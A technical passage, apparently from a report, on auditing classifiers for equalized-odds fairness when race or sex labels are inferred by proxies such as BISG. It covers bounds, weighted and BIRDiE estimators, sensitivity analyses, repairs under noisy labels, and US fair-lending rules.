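Among people with the same proxy values, let s be the share who belong to the minority and c the share in one cell, for instance those who would repay and were accepted. The share in both is at least max(0, c + s − 1) and at most min(c, s). The lower limit is above zero when c + s exceeds 1, because the two groups must then overlap.

To find the minority's lowest possible true positive rate, the auditor uses the lower limit on the number of minority members among accepted people who would repay, and the upper limit among rejected people who would repay. Each is summed over all proxy values. Assigning everyone else to the majority gives that group its highest possible rate. Swapping the limits gives the other end of the range. With two groups, every value in the range, including both ends, fits the data, so narrowing the range requires more information or another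 assumption.

Suppose the lender's recorded group is the only proxy. The auditor knows from an outside source that 2,100 of the 2,450 applicants labeled minority belong to the minority, as do 900 of the 7,550 labeled majority. The source does not show how many of them would repay.

| Applicants who would repay | Total | Fewest minority members | Most minority members |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minority label, accepted | 580 | 230 | 580 |
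| Minority label, rejected | 320 | 0 | 320 |
| Majority label, accepted | 3,220 | 0 | 900 |
| Majority label, rejected | 880 | 0 | 880 |

At one extreme, 230 accepted and 1,200 rejected applicants belong to the minority. Its true positive rate is then 16%, the majority's is 100%, and the gap is 84 points. At the other extreme, the minority has 1,480 accepted members and no rejected ones, so its true positive rate is 34 points higher than the majority's. The true gap of 20 points is inside this range, but the auditor cannot tell which group has the lower rate.

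Better information about the people with one outcome narrows the range a good deal. Suppose the auditor also learns that 700 of the 900 repayers with the minority label belong to the minority, as do 300 of the 4,100 with the majority label. The range then runs from 15 points in the minority's favour to 47.5 points against it. This auditor knows the global transition matrix exactly, so all of the remaining width comes from not knowing whether the errors are related to the decisions. Assuming conditional independence would reduce the range to the single value of 20.

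### How wide the range is in real data

Kallus and colleagues tried the method on US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, in which applicants had reported their race. They hid race for 14,903 applications and used county, income, or both as the proxy. The data do not show who defaulted, so the study covers gaps in approval rates, not error rates. Every range contained the true gap, but all were wide and included zero. Adding income to county barely narrowed them. Sampling error was small compared with the width of the ranges, so a larger sample would have changed little.

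With income as the only proxy, the range narrowed under the added assumption that the relationship between race and approval is similar for people with similar incomes. The narrower range suggested that White applicants had a higher approval rate than Black applicants or about the same one. The size of any advantage remained very uncertain, and the two separate data sets cannot confirm the assumption.

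Their other application, on warfarin dosing, does cover true positive rates. Warfarin is a blood thinner whose right dose varies greatly between patients. Doctors had found the best dose for 4,891 White, Black and Asian patients by adjusting it over several weeks. A linear regression predicted who needed a high dose, meaning more than 35 mg a week. The true positive rate was the share of patients needing a high dose for whom the regression predicted one.

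The proxies here were patients' current medicines and their variants of two genes, which are related to both race and the right dose. With the genetic proxy, the range showed that Asian patients had a lower true positive rate than the others. With genes and medicines together, the range also showed that Black patients had a higher rate than the others combined. With every proxy, it remained unclear whether White or Black patients had the higher rate.

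A lender will seldom have a proxy as informative as these genes. It also needs outside data on group shares that fit its applicants. The mix of surnames and addresses may differ, but people with the same surname and address must be as likely to belong to each group in the outside data as they are among the applicants. If the Black residents of a neighbourhood apply for loans more often than their White neighbours, census shares do not meet this condition, and the true gap may lie outside the calculated range.

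### A worst case for accurate labels

An auditor who knows only how many labels are wrong overall can use a simpler formula from *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors* (Bharti, Yi and Sulam, 2023). The formula applies the same inequalities with the recorded group as the only proxy.

Among people with one outcome, let n̂₁ and n̂₀ be the numbers with the minority and majority labels, and let k₁ and k₀ be the numbers of these whom the classifier accepted. Let u₀ be the number of minority members in the whole data set who have the majority label, and u₁ the number of majority members who have the minority label. In counts, the highest and lowest possible values of the minority's rate minus the majority's are

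highest = (k₁ + u₀) / (n̂₁ + u₀ − u₁) − (k₀ − u₀) / (n̂₀ − u₀ + u₁),

lowest = (k₁ − u₁) / (n̂₁ + u₀ − u₁) − (k₀ + u₁) / (n̂₀ − u₀ + u₁).

The worst-case gap is the lowest or highest possible gap, whichever is further from zero. In both extremes, every mislabelled person in the data has the outcome being examined. At the lowest gap, the classifier also rejected all the mislabelled minority members and accepted all the mislabelled majority members.

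The formula therefore requires that, for each label and outcome, the number of people accepted and the number rejected each be at least as large as the number of people wrongly given that label in the whole data set. The auditor can check this condition, unlike conditional independence, because it involves only known counts. The lender narrowly fails it, because its records give the majority label to 900 minority members, but only 880 rejected applicants with that label would have repaid.

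Suppose the lender buys a much better proxy, which mislabels 5% of the minority and 1% of the majority at random. Of the 10,000 applicants, 150 minority and 70 majority members now have the wrong label. Among those who would repay, the lender accepted 602 of the 990 with the minority label and 3,198 of the 4,010 with the majority label. The measured gap is 18.9 points, close to the true 20. The formula gives

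lowest = 532/1,070 − 3,268/3,930 = −33.4 points,

highest = 752/1,070 − 3,048/3,930 = −7.3 points.

The auditor can conclude that the minority does worse by between 7.3 and 33.4 points. With a tolerance of 15 points, the audit is still inconclusive, even though almost 98% of the labels are right.

Bharti and colleagues call their bound tight, meaning that some population would have a gap that large, but they consider such populations unlikely. The two error rates also cannot both reach their worst case at once. For this proxy, the largest possible gap in false positive rates is 20.9 points, which would require all 220 mislabelled people to be applicants who would not repay.

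#### The bound on X-rays and census records

Bharti and colleagues studied a classifier that detects abnormalities in chest X-rays. They hid each patient's sex and used a program to infer it from the image. The program was wrong for only 2.3% of people. The upper bound on the gap between men's and women's true positive rates was about 10 percentage points, and it fell to 6 after they adjusted the classifier to minimize the bound.

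On California census data, the classifier predicted which people with low incomes had public health insurance, and the program that inferred sex was wrong for 7% of them. The bound on the true positive rate was usable, but the bound on the false positive rate was not, because the classifier produced too few false positives to satisfy the condition. In another test, the program used names to separate French from Spanish footballers and was wrong for 5.3%. The French players' measured false positive rate was 10%, and the condition required at least 10%.

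These failures are a problem for equalized odds because it requires both error rates. A classifier that rarely makes one kind of error easily violates the condition, even though auditors would hope to see such a classifier. The auditor can then use the general inequalities, which hold for any counts.

### Weighting people by their probabilities

Auditors often want one figure instead of a range. If they have BISG probabilities, there are two common ways to get it. A thresholded estimator assigns each person to a group if the probability for that group exceeds a cut-off, and drops everyone who has no probability above it. A weighted estimator keeps everyone and counts a person with a 70% probability of belonging to a group as 0.7 of a member. For approval rates, the weighted estimate for group a is

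Σ P(A = a | Z) · Ŷ / Σ P(A = a | Z),

where Z stands for the proxy values and the sums run over all applicants.

Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, derived the bias of both estimators. In a large sample with correct probabilities, the weighted estimate for group a is too high by

−E[Cov(1(A = a), Ŷ | Z)] / P(A = a),

where 1(A = a) is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. The covariance is positive if, among people with the same proxy values, members of the group are accepted more often than others. If decisions are unrelated to group among such people, it is zero and the estimate is unbiased.

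Their paper uses two invented towns to show how the estimators can go wrong. Each town has 100 advantaged and 100 disadvantaged residents, and neighbourhood is the only proxy for group. The rich neighbourhood has 70 advantaged and 30 disadvantaged residents, and the poor one has the reverse. In one town, the lender accepts everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one. In the other, the lender accepts more people in the rich neighbourhood than in the poor one, but favours disadvantaged applicants within each neighbourhood.

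| Acceptance rate | All rich accepted | Disadvantaged favoured locally |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rich area, advantaged | 100% | 70% |
| Rich area, disadvantaged | 100% | 80% |
| Poor area, advantaged | 0% | 20% |
| Poor area, disadvantaged | 0% | 30% |
| True gap (points) | 40 | 10 |
| Thresholded gap (points) | 100 | 46 |
| Weighted gap (points) | 40 | 18.4 |

With a cut-off of 50%, thresholding labels everyone in the rich neighbourhood advantaged and everyone in the poor one disadvantaged. In the town where acceptance depends only on wealth, this moves 30 accepted people out of the disadvantaged group and 30 rejected people into it, so the measured gap is 100 points instead of 40. Weighting gives the correct gap in that town, because group makes no difference to acceptance within a neighbourhood. It overstates the gap in the other town, where disadvantaged people are accepted more often than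 their advantaged neighbours.

Real lending data are more likely to have the opposite pattern. Chen and colleagues examined about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, using the racial make-up of the census tract as the proxy. Most people lived in tracts where White applicants had a higher approval rate than their Black or Hispanic neighbours. Weighting therefore understated the gaps between White applicants and these two groups, while thresholding overstated them.

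The overstatement tended to be larger at higher cut-offs. Raising the cut-off from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63%. The 50% cut-off did better here because errors from differences within and between tracts partly cancelled, but they need not do so elsewhere, so it is not safer in general. For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, thresholding could either overstate or understate the gap.

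If the classifier is a fixed rule, an auditor can make the covariance zero by including all of the classifier's inputs in the proxy, because people with the same proxy values then get the same decision. The auditor would need the probability of group membership given income, credit history and every other input, which census tables do not supply.

#### From approval rates to error rates

Chen and colleagues analyze approval rates. To compute a weighted true positive rate, the auditor restricts both sums to people with Y = 1. The probabilities should then also be conditional on Y = 1, but BISG's probabilities are for everyone with a given surname and address, whether or not they would repay.

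The lender's weighted gap of 9.2 points in the previous section used the probabilities of belonging to the minority among applicants who would repay, which are 78% with the minority label and 7% with the majority label. Over all applicants, these probabilities rise to 86% and 12%, because a larger share of those who would not repay belong to the minority, and the weighted gap becomes 8.1 points. The bias would disappear if both the outcome and the decision were unrelated to group, given the proxy. Kallus and colleagues point out that this assumption identifies the gap exactly, but they consider it unrealistic for a few proxies such as surname and location.

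### When only the direction of the bias is known

The sign of the covariance may be easier to judge than its size. If minority members have lower approval rates than majority members with the same proxy probability, the weighted gap is a lower limit on the true gap. Elzayn and colleagues use the regression estimate described earlier as the upper limit. The approach also works for true and false positive rates.

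Weak proxies can make the upper limit useless. In the town where wealth alone decides, the acceptance rates of the two neighbourhoods differ by 100 points and the probabilities by 0.4, so the regression estimate, which is the upper limit, is 250 points. The lower limit of 40 equals the true gap. In the town that favours disadvantaged applicants locally, the limits are 18.4 and 115, both above the true gap of 10. Without a labelled sample to reveal such cases, the limits are only as reliable as the auditor's judgement about who does better among similar people.

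### Using surnames to separate the groups

McCartan and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race Is Not Observed*, replace the weighted estimator's assumption with the assumption that the outcome is unrelated to surname among people of the same race who live in the same place and share the same other observed characteristics. Their method, BIRDiE (Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation), takes BISG probabilities as input.

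The weighted estimator instead assumes that the outcome is unrelated to race among people with the same surname, place and other recorded characteristics. In a lending audit, that rules out any difference in approval between Black and White neighbours who share a surname and recorded characteristics, which may be the difference the auditor is looking for. BIRDiE allows such a difference, but assumes that two Black neighbours do not have different chances of approval because of their surnames.

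A simple case shows how this can determine the gap. Suppose that, among the people in one neighbourhood who would repay, 90% of those with one surname belong to the majority, compared with 20% of those with another. The lender accepts 78% of the people with the first surname and 64% of those with the other. If surname makes no difference within a group, the majority's rate r₀ and the minority's rate r₁ satisfy

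0.78 = 0.9r₀ + 0.1r₁,

0.64 = 0.2r₀ + 0.8r₁.

Solving the two equations gives acceptance rates of 80% and 60%, a gap of 20 points. If the surnames are equally common, the weighted estimator gives 75.5% and 65.6%, a gap of 9.9 points, because it assigns everyone with the same surname the same acceptance rate, whatever their group. BIRDiE fits a statistical model to many surnames and places instead of solving two equations.

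BIRDiE's assumption resembles conditional independence, with the surname in place of the recorded label, but it has to hold only within each place. Proxy errors can therefore vary between rich and poor neighbourhoods without violating it. Differences within a neighbourhood can violate it, for instance if Asian Americans whose surnames come from different countries also have different incomes. The assumption also fails if a loan officer treats applicants differently because of their names, and it can fail if women who took the surname of a husband from another group live in richer households than those who did not.

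BIRDiE estimates how an outcome is distributed within each race, so it directly gives approval rates and other mean outcomes. To get error rates, an auditor could treat each combination of Y and Ŷ as a separate category and estimate how common the four categories are in each group. A group's true positive rate is then the share who would repay and were accepted, divided by the share who would repay. This requires surname to be unrelated to the combination of repayment and decision, not only to the decision.

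### Varying the size of the error

If no assumption seems secure, the auditor can calculate how the result changes as the proxy's errors grow. Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, developed a sensitivity analysis of this kind for weighted error rates. For a false negative rate, which is 100% minus the true positive rate, it depends on two quantities that the auditor cannot observe:

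- d₀ is the average probability of belonging to the group minus the group's true share, among people with Y = 1 whom the classifier rejected.
- d₁ is the same difference among people with Y = 1 whom it accepted.

(The paper calls them ε and ε′, but ε already stands for privacy here.) Let F be the false negative rate of everyone together, F_w the group's weighted false negative rate, and s the group's true share of the people with Y = 1. In a large sample, the weighted rate minus the true one is

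bias = [F(1 − F_w)d₀ − F_w(1 − F)d₁] / s.

When d₀ is positive, the probabilities overestimate how many of the rejected belong to the group, which makes the rate too high. When d₁ is positive, they overestimate how many of the accepted belong to it, which makes the rate too low. Because the errors are divided by s, errors of the same size distort the rate more for a small group.

Take the lender's original records and the probabilities of 86% and 12%. Among the 1,200 rejected applicants who would repay, these imply 379 minority members instead of the actual 400, so d₀ is −1.7 points. Among the 3,800 accepted ones, they imply 881 instead of 600, so d₁ is 7.4 points. With F = 24%, F_w = 30.1% and s = 20%, the bias is −9.9 points. Subtracting it from 30.1% gives the true rate of 40%. (The paper's instructions say to add the bias to the estimate, but its own definition requires subtraction.)

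#### Choosing the ranges

The auditor picks a range for each error and recalculates the rate at the extremes. The largest d₀ with the smallest d₁ gives one end of the range for the rate, and the smallest d₀ with the largest d₁ gives the other. Repeating this on bootstrap samples also accounts for sampling error. The group's true share of the accepted or the rejected must lie between 0 and 100%, which sets outer limits, but these are usually too wide to be useful.

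In simulations with two groups of nearly equal size, Wastvedt and colleagues found that allowing for errors of up to 2 points either way covered the bias when the link between group and outcome was moderate, and 3 points when it was strong. Less accurate probabilities needed wider ranges. An auditor should not apply these figures to a smaller group. Allowing the lender's two errors to vary by 3 points either way gives a range of 24% to 36% for the minority false negative rate, which misses the true 40%.

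The auditor can do better by using s, which the formula requires anyway. The average probability among applicants who would repay is 25.2% and the minority's true share is 20%, so the probabilities are 5.2 points too high on average. This ties the two errors together:

F · d₀ + (1 − F) · d₁ = 5.2 points.

If d₀ is within 3 points of zero, d₁ must be between 5.9 and 7.8 points, and the false negative rate must be between 34% and 42%. The published procedure lets the two errors vary separately, so it includes combinations that are inconsistent with the known value of s.

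Wastvedt and colleagues also give a bound that doesn't require choosing ranges: the size of the bias is at most (1 + F_w) times the relative error in the group's estimated share of people with Y = 1. For the lender's minority, this is 1.30 × 26%, or 34 points, more than three times the actual bias. The bound requires the total error among rejected people with Y = 1 to be no larger than the total error among all people with Y = 1. If the lender used the more suitable probabilities of 78% and 7%, the errors among accepted and rejected people would cancel, so the estimated share would be exactly right and the bound would be zero. The false negative rate would still be 8.7 points too low, which is possible because the bound's condition fails.

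#### An osteoporosis tool

Wastvedt and colleagues applied the sensitivity analysis to a replica of a tool that selects women for osteoporosis testing. They built the replica from 2016 and 2017 US Medicare records and tested it on 100,000 records. The outcome was an osteoporosis diagnosis within six months of a fracture. The group probabilities came from BISG and from a version that adds first names. The researchers took s from published osteoporosis rates and population figures, and excluded Asian American and Pacific Islander women and multiracial women because they found no accurate rates for them.

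For the remaining four groups, they tried five sizes of error. Two came from comparing each proxy's average probabilities with true group shares in health insurance data. For the other three, they assumed that the estimated shares were off by 5%, 10% or 20% of their true value. They calculated each case twice, once with errors in the group probabilities unrelated to the tool's mistakes and once with the two perfectly correlated.

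When the errors were unrelated, some differences in false positive rates between groups remained even at high levels of error. When the errors were perfectly correlated and the error level was 20%, the ranges of all four groups overlapped. At the error level of the proxy with first names, bias was small in both cases. Hispanic women had low false positive rates, and Black women had low false negative rates. By a measure that combines the two rates, both groups benefited more from the tool than White women and American Indian and Alaska Native women.

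Wastvedt and colleagues think BISG's errors are probably unrelated to osteoporosis, since they see no reason why the disease should depend on having an unusual name for one's group or being a minority in one's neighbourhood. But the outcome is a diagnosis, and BISG's errors also vary with neighbourhood income. If richer women are more likely to be diagnosed, the errors may be related to the outcome.

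Using average errors from a whole population is also risky. The lender's probabilities average 30% over all applicants, which equals the minority's share. An auditor who estimated the errors from that comparison would set both to zero and leave the minority's false negative rate at 30.1%, almost 10 points too low.

### What each method needs and returns

The methods differ in how much the auditor must know or assume, and some were developed for approval rates or other mean outcomes.

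| Method | What the auditor needs | Main assumption | Result | Covers error rates? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Range of possible gaps | Outcomes and decisions by proxy value; group shares by proxy value | The group shares fit the audited people | Lowest and highest possible gap | Yes |
| Worst-case formula | Outcomes and decisions by recorded group; total wrong labels of each kind | Enough accepted and rejected people under each label | Largest possible gap between two groups | Yes |
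| Thresholded estimator | Group probabilities and a cut-off | Several sources of error happen to cancel | One gap | Bias analysed for approval rates only |
| Weighted estimator | Group probabilities | Decision unrelated to group, given the proxy | One gap | Yes, if the probabilities also fit each outcome |
| Weighted and regression limits | Group probabilities; a small labelled sample for checking | Both links with acceptance have the same direction | Lower and upper limit on the gap | Yes |
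| BIRDiE | Surnames, places and BISG probabilities | Outcome unrelated to surname, given race, place and other data | Mean outcome for each group | Only by combining outcome and decision |
| Sensitivity analysis | Group probabilities; group shares for each outcome; ranges for two errors | The true errors lie within the ranges | Range for each group's rate | Yes |

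## Auditing a classifier that was repaired with the same group labels

A lender whose classifier fails an audit will probably try to repair it using the lender's existing group labels. If an auditor then tests the repaired classifier with the same labels, the measured gap can be zero while much of the true gap remains. Dividing the measured gap by the shrinkage factor does not correct this, because the repair has made the labelling errors correlated with the decisions.

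### How postprocessing equalizes the rates

Along with the equalized-odds criterion, Hardt and colleagues proposed a repair called postprocessing. It leaves the classifier as it is and changes some of its decisions at random. Each group gets two probabilities: v, the chance that an accepted person stays accepted, and w, the chance that a rejected person becomes accepted. If the classifier accepted a share r of the group's members with a given outcome, the new share is

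v·r + w·(1 − r).

When the lender decides, it does not know who will repay, so v and w must be the same for both outcomes. Solving a linear program gives the values of v and w that equalize both rates across the groups with as few wrong decisions as possible.

The lender's true positive rates by recorded group are 78.5% for the majority label and 64.4% for the minority label, and its false positive rates are 11.7% and 19.0%. Both rates are worse for people with the minority label, and random changes cannot make their decisions more accurate. The best solution therefore leaves those decisions unchanged and makes decisions for people with the majority label less accurate, with v at 79% and w at 11%. Both labels then have a true positive rate of 64.4% and a false positive rate of 19.0%, and the share of wrong decisions rises from 19% to 27%.

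### What the second audit misses

The problem is easiest to see if the lender equalizes only the true positive rates, a weaker criterion called equality of opportunity. The lender withdraws acceptances at random from people with the majority label until their true positive rate is also 64.4%. Of the accepted applicants with that label who would repay, 578 (18%) lose their loans.

| Applicants who would repay | Accepted before | Accepted after | Rate after |
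| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority label (4,100) | 3,220 | 2,642 | 64.4% |
| Minority label (900) | 580 | 580 | 64.4% |
| True majority (4,000) | 3,200 | 2,654 | 66.4% |
| True minority (1,000) | 600 | 568 | 56.8% |

After the repair, the measured gap is zero, but the true gap is 9.6 points. The repair lowers the acceptance rate of the 300 minority members with the majority label from 60% to 49%, although it was meant to help them. The 200 majority members with the minority label keep their rate of 80%.

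Correcting with the global matrix also gives a gap of zero. Of the 3,222 people now accepted, 580 have the minority label, so the corrected count is (580 − 0.05 × 3,222)/0.65 = 644 minority members, or 64.4%. The majority's corrected rate is the same. The matrix still describes the labels correctly, since 30% of the minority and 5% of the majority are mislabelled as before. But the errors are no longer unrelated to the decisions:

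| Share with the wrong label after the repair | Accepted | Rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minority | 26% | 35% |
| Majority | 6% | 3% |

Local matrices built from these rates recover 568 accepted and 432 rejected minority members, and therefore the 9.6-point gap. The auditor can reuse an earlier validation sample for this if it is sorted by the new decisions. However, a sample may easily miss the link, because an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 26% and 35% requires about 800 minority applicants who would repay.

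An auditor who has the original decisions can avoid estimating local matrices. Mozannar and colleagues give a formula that starts from the corrected rates before the repair, which here are 80% and 60%, and applies the repair to them. A minority member whom the classifier accepted has a 70% chance of carrying the minority label and keeping the loan for certain, and a 30% chance of carrying the majority label and keeping it with probability 82%. The minority's new rate is therefore

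60% × (0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.82) = 56.8%.

The same calculation gives 66.4% for the majority. It requires conditional independence only for the original decisions, so a lender has good reason to keep those decisions on file, along with the probabilities used in the repair.

The full equalized-odds repair has the same flaw. It reduces both measured gaps to zero, but the true gaps are still 8.6 points in true positive rates and 3.9 points in false positive rates, down from 20 and 10. The classifier would now correctly pass an audit with a tolerance of 15 points, but it would also pass wrongly at a tolerance of 5.

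A classifier with equal true positive rates across the true groups can also look unfair when audited with the same labels. The lender would have to withdraw 34% of acceptances from people with the majority label, instead of 18%, to equalize the true groups' rates at 53.8%. The rates by label would then be 51.5% for the majority and 64.4% for the minority, a measured gap of 13 points against the majority. A global correction would increase that gap to 18 points. If the lender adjusted the classifier until the measured gap disappeared, it would undo part of the repair.

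### When a repair with noisy labels still helps

In 2020 Awasthi and colleagues asked when postprocessing with wrong labels is at least harmless. They proved that it does not increase either true gap if two conditions hold:

- The original classifier's decisions satisfy conditional independence.
- For each outcome, the two groups' error rates add up to no more than 1, and neither rate is 100%.

They also assume that the labels are wrong only in the data used to choose the probabilities, and that the repaired classifier receives each person's true group when it makes a decision. That could be realistic for an employer with unreliable old records whose new applicants state their gender, but not for a lender that infers race from names both when choosing the probabilities and when making decisions.

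Under these assumptions, the remaining gap is provably at most the true gap times (1 − the shrinkage factor). For the lender, this limit is 20 × 0.295 = 5.9 points in true positive rates. The original audit understated the gap by the same 5.9 points, so the repair may leave in place the part of the gap that the audit missed. If the lender chose its withdrawal rate from the records but applied it by true group, the remaining gap would be 5.6 points, just under the limit. Applying the rate by recorded group leaves a gap of 9.6 points, which exceeds the limit.

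The guarantee can fail even when very few labels are wrong. Awasthi and colleagues constructed a classifier that accepts 65% of group 0 and 60% of group 1 among people with Y = 1, and nobody with Y = 0. The only labeling errors are that 15% of the rejected members of group 0 with Y = 1 are recorded as group 1, which is about 5% of all group 0 members with Y = 1. These errors raise group 0's measured acceptance rate to 68.6% and lower group 1's to 57.0%, because they move rejected people from group 0's record to group 1's. The repair therefore withdraws 17% of group 0's acceptances, which reduces its true rate from 5 points above group 1's to 54%, 6 points below it.

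Labels that are worse than random break the second condition, and the repair can then widen the gap.

Awasthi and colleagues also tested the repair on real data. One classifier predicted whether people had used a given drug in the past decade, and another program guessed their gender from two personality scores and was wrong for 40% of them. Using the guesses to choose the repair's probabilities reduced the gap in true positive rates for amphetamines from 8.5 points to 7.6, and the gap in false positive rates from 10.6 to 6.5. For cannabis, the gap in false positive rates rose from 5.2 points to 7.3. They attribute this to small samples, because repairing with the true gender had also increased that gap. In a test on the Adult census data, they put errors only in the group labels of people the classifier had misjudged. The true gap after the repair then grew sharply even at moderate error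 levels.

Wrong labels usually make the repaired classifier more accurate, because they hide part of the gap, so the repair changes fewer decisions. The lender's full repair raises the share of wrong decisions to 27% with its actual records and would raise it to 30% with perfect ones. A company that compares repairs by accuracy and measured gap could therefore prefer the worse labels. Awasthi and colleagues proved that wrong labels cannot reduce accuracy in a special case with equal group sizes, equally common outcomes and a single error rate. They first conjectured that this was true more generally, then found exceptions in which the loss of accuracy was tiny.

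### Building the errors into the repair

A developer can account for the errors in the group labels when training or repairing the classifier, rather than assume that the conditions hold. The available methods differ in how much information about T they require.

The method of Lamy and colleagues requires only the shrinkage factor for each outcome. Many training methods accept a limit on the gap, so a developer can set that limit to the desired tolerance multiplied by the factor. Lamy and colleagues used the reductions approach in their experiments, which repeatedly retrains a classifier with heavier penalties for mistakes that widen the gap. Overestimating the factor makes the limit too loose. If the lender wanted a true gap of at most 10 points in true positive rates but used a factor of 0.85 instead of 0.705, it would set the limit at 8.5 points instead of 7.05 and could end up with a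 true gap of 12.

If the limit is zero, the factor makes no difference, and the developer needs to know nothing about T except that the labels are better than random. But Mozannar and colleagues point out that training rarely achieves a gap of exactly zero, so the factor still matters in practice.

Lamy and colleagues' classifier uses the group in training but not when it makes decisions, which they describe as a common legal restriction. This also makes the second audit easier, because labelling errors that are random, as with privacy noise, remain unrelated to the new decisions, so the global correction still works. The auditor should test the classifier on people who were not in the training data, because a flexible model can equalize the rates on that data without equalizing them for other people.

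Mozannar and colleagues add a second step to try to remove that weakness. They train a classifier on half of the data, without using the recorded group in its decisions, and then postprocess it on the other half. They still assign probabilities by recorded group, but choose them to equalize the estimated *true* rates, as in the example where the lender withdraws 34% of acceptances. The postprocessing requires the exact probability of every labelling error, which is known for a privacy scheme but not for a proxy. In a 2020 test on the Adult data, adding the second step gave smaller gaps between men and women than the first step alone at every privacy level, but also lower accuracy.

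A third method, from Celis and colleagues (2021), estimates "de-noised" constraints for training, as summarized in *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes* (Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson, 2023). In effect, it corrects each candidate classifier's group rates with T before comparing them. This requires the whole matrix, not just one factor, but it can also handle more than two groups.

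### Tests with wrong labels in the training data

Ghosh and colleagues compared 14 classifiers on four data sets. They switched each person's recorded sex with a probability between 10% and 90%, trained the classifiers on the altered data, and measured the gaps by true sex. Mozannar and colleagues' method did consistently well, as did a method that does not use sex at all and two fairness methods that make no allowance for wrong labels, one of them a version of the reductions approach. Two other methods designed for noisy labels did poorly because one was inaccurate and the other gave unstable results. The two least fair classifiers used forms of postprocessing other than the one Hardt and colleagues proposed, and they were the least fair even when every label was right.

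This is weaker evidence for ignoring labelling errors than it seems. On two of the four data sets, classifiers trained without regard to fairness already came close to equalized odds, so there was little to repair. The measure also averages the signed differences in true and false positive rates, so they can cancel. For example, the lender's original classifier would score only −5, although its true positive rate is 20 points lower for the minority and its false positive rate is 10 points higher.

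The comparison also did not settle which way of using T is best. Ghosh and colleagues ran Mozannar and colleagues' method with the same privacy setting at every noise level, so it did not receive the actual error rates, although other settings made little difference. They left out Celis and colleagues' method because its code did not support equalized odds, and they did not test Lamy and colleagues' rescaled limit on its own.

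Two 2026 experiments found that wrong labels can do considerable damage. In *FAIRSPLIT*, Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict whether a celebrity's photograph was labelled "attractive". Their method separates the features that carry information about gender from those that the classifier may use. They measured the gap between the shares of all men and all women whom the classifier predicted to be "attractive" (the selection rates), so the results do not show what happened to true and false positive rates.

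| Gender labels in training | Selection-rate gap (points) | Average precision (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All correct | 18.3 | 80.4 |
| 10% wrong | 28.3 | 82.8 |
| 30% wrong | 53.1 | 85.5 |
| 10% missing | 21.8 | 81.0 |
| 30% missing | 28.0 | 81.4 |
| No fairness training | 52.8 | 84.5 |

With 30% of labels wrong, the method no longer reduced the gap. Average precision, a measure of how well the classifier ranks people, rose as the labels got worse, much as accuracy did with Awasthi and colleagues' repair. Leaving out 30% of the labels did about as much harm as getting 10% wrong. For this method, a proxy that leaves doubtful cases blank might therefore be better than one that guesses, although the labels here were missing at random and a proxy's blanks would not be random.

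Dentcheva and Tian (2026), in *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures*, measured true positive rates, which are closer to what an equalized-odds audit needs. In each of 100 repetitions, they switched the recorded sex of 20% of the people in their training sample from the Adult data and kept the test labels clean. The next table gives the lower of the two sexes' true positive rates divided by the higher, so 1 means equal rates.

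| Training method | Correct labels | 20% wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No fairness constraint | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Reductions approach | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Limit on covariance | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Dentcheva and Tian's method | 0.95 | 0.95 |

With wrong group labels, the share of runs in which a significance test found unequal rates rose from 12% to 33% for the reductions approach, but only from 6% to 8% for the method that limits the covariance between a person's group and the classifier's score. The covariance method was probably less affected because random labelling errors multiply this covariance by a constant. Keeping it near zero for the recorded groups therefore keeps it near zero for the true groups, even if the developer does not know the constant. This would no longer hold if the labelling errors were related to the scores.

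## Rules and practice for audits that use inferred group labels

Auditors often infer group labels because the law prevents them from collecting real ones or because people are reluctant to answer. Several rules in the United States and Europe now cover collecting or inferring protected attributes, but none of the rules described below prescribes a way to measure or correct labelling errors.

### US lending

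Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally bars lenders from asking about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers the regulation, lists the exceptions in *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*. Lenders generally have to ask when someone applies for a home loan or for some small-business loans, and any lender may ask as part of a self-test of its own compliance. Applicants may refuse to answer.

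A self-test seems the natural way for a lender to get a validation sample, provided it includes rejected applicants. But the rule also lets lenders fill in missing answers from an applicant's appearance or surname if they disclose it. An auditor should leave those entries out, because checking a surname-based proxy against labels inferred from surnames would make the proxy look too accurate.

The CFPB used BISG for loans without recorded race. Its 2014 paper, *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity*, explains and assesses the method. The bureau also published its code, but in its *proxy methodology* it reserves the right to alter the method in particular analyses. Regulation B does not prescribe a proxy or set a standard for a proxy's errors.

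The bureau has since stopped bringing the cases for which it mainly needed the proxy. Under disparate-impact liability, a lender could break the law with a policy that harmed one group more than others and had no legitimate business justification, even if nobody intended the harm. In April 2026 the bureau removed this standard from Regulation B and declared that the act does not recognize such liability (CFPB, *Regulations and policy*). The change took effect on July 21 (CFPB, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, 2026). The bureau had already closed the parts of its open investigations that relied on disparate impact and terminated earlier orders based on it (CFPB, *Fair lending report of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau 2024*). Berry reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission has also ended such enforcement (*FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate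 impact*, 2026).

*Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes a suit against the new rule that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community-development association filed on October 29. It is the second challenge to the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. The outcome will affect what a measured gap can prove in law, but not how accurately a lender has to measure it.

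### The Ally Bank case

In December 2013 the CFPB and the Justice Department ordered the car lender Ally to pay $80 million to borrowers. Car dealers could add a markup to Ally's interest rate, and the agencies concluded that Black, Hispanic and Asian borrowers had paid higher markups than comparable White borrowers. The difference was about 0.29 percentage points for Black borrowers.

Ally's data contained no information on race or ethnicity, an objection Craig (2016) raised in *The Problems In CFPB Process For Identifying Race*. Craig expected the CFPB to contact many borrowers outside the groups it meant to compensate.

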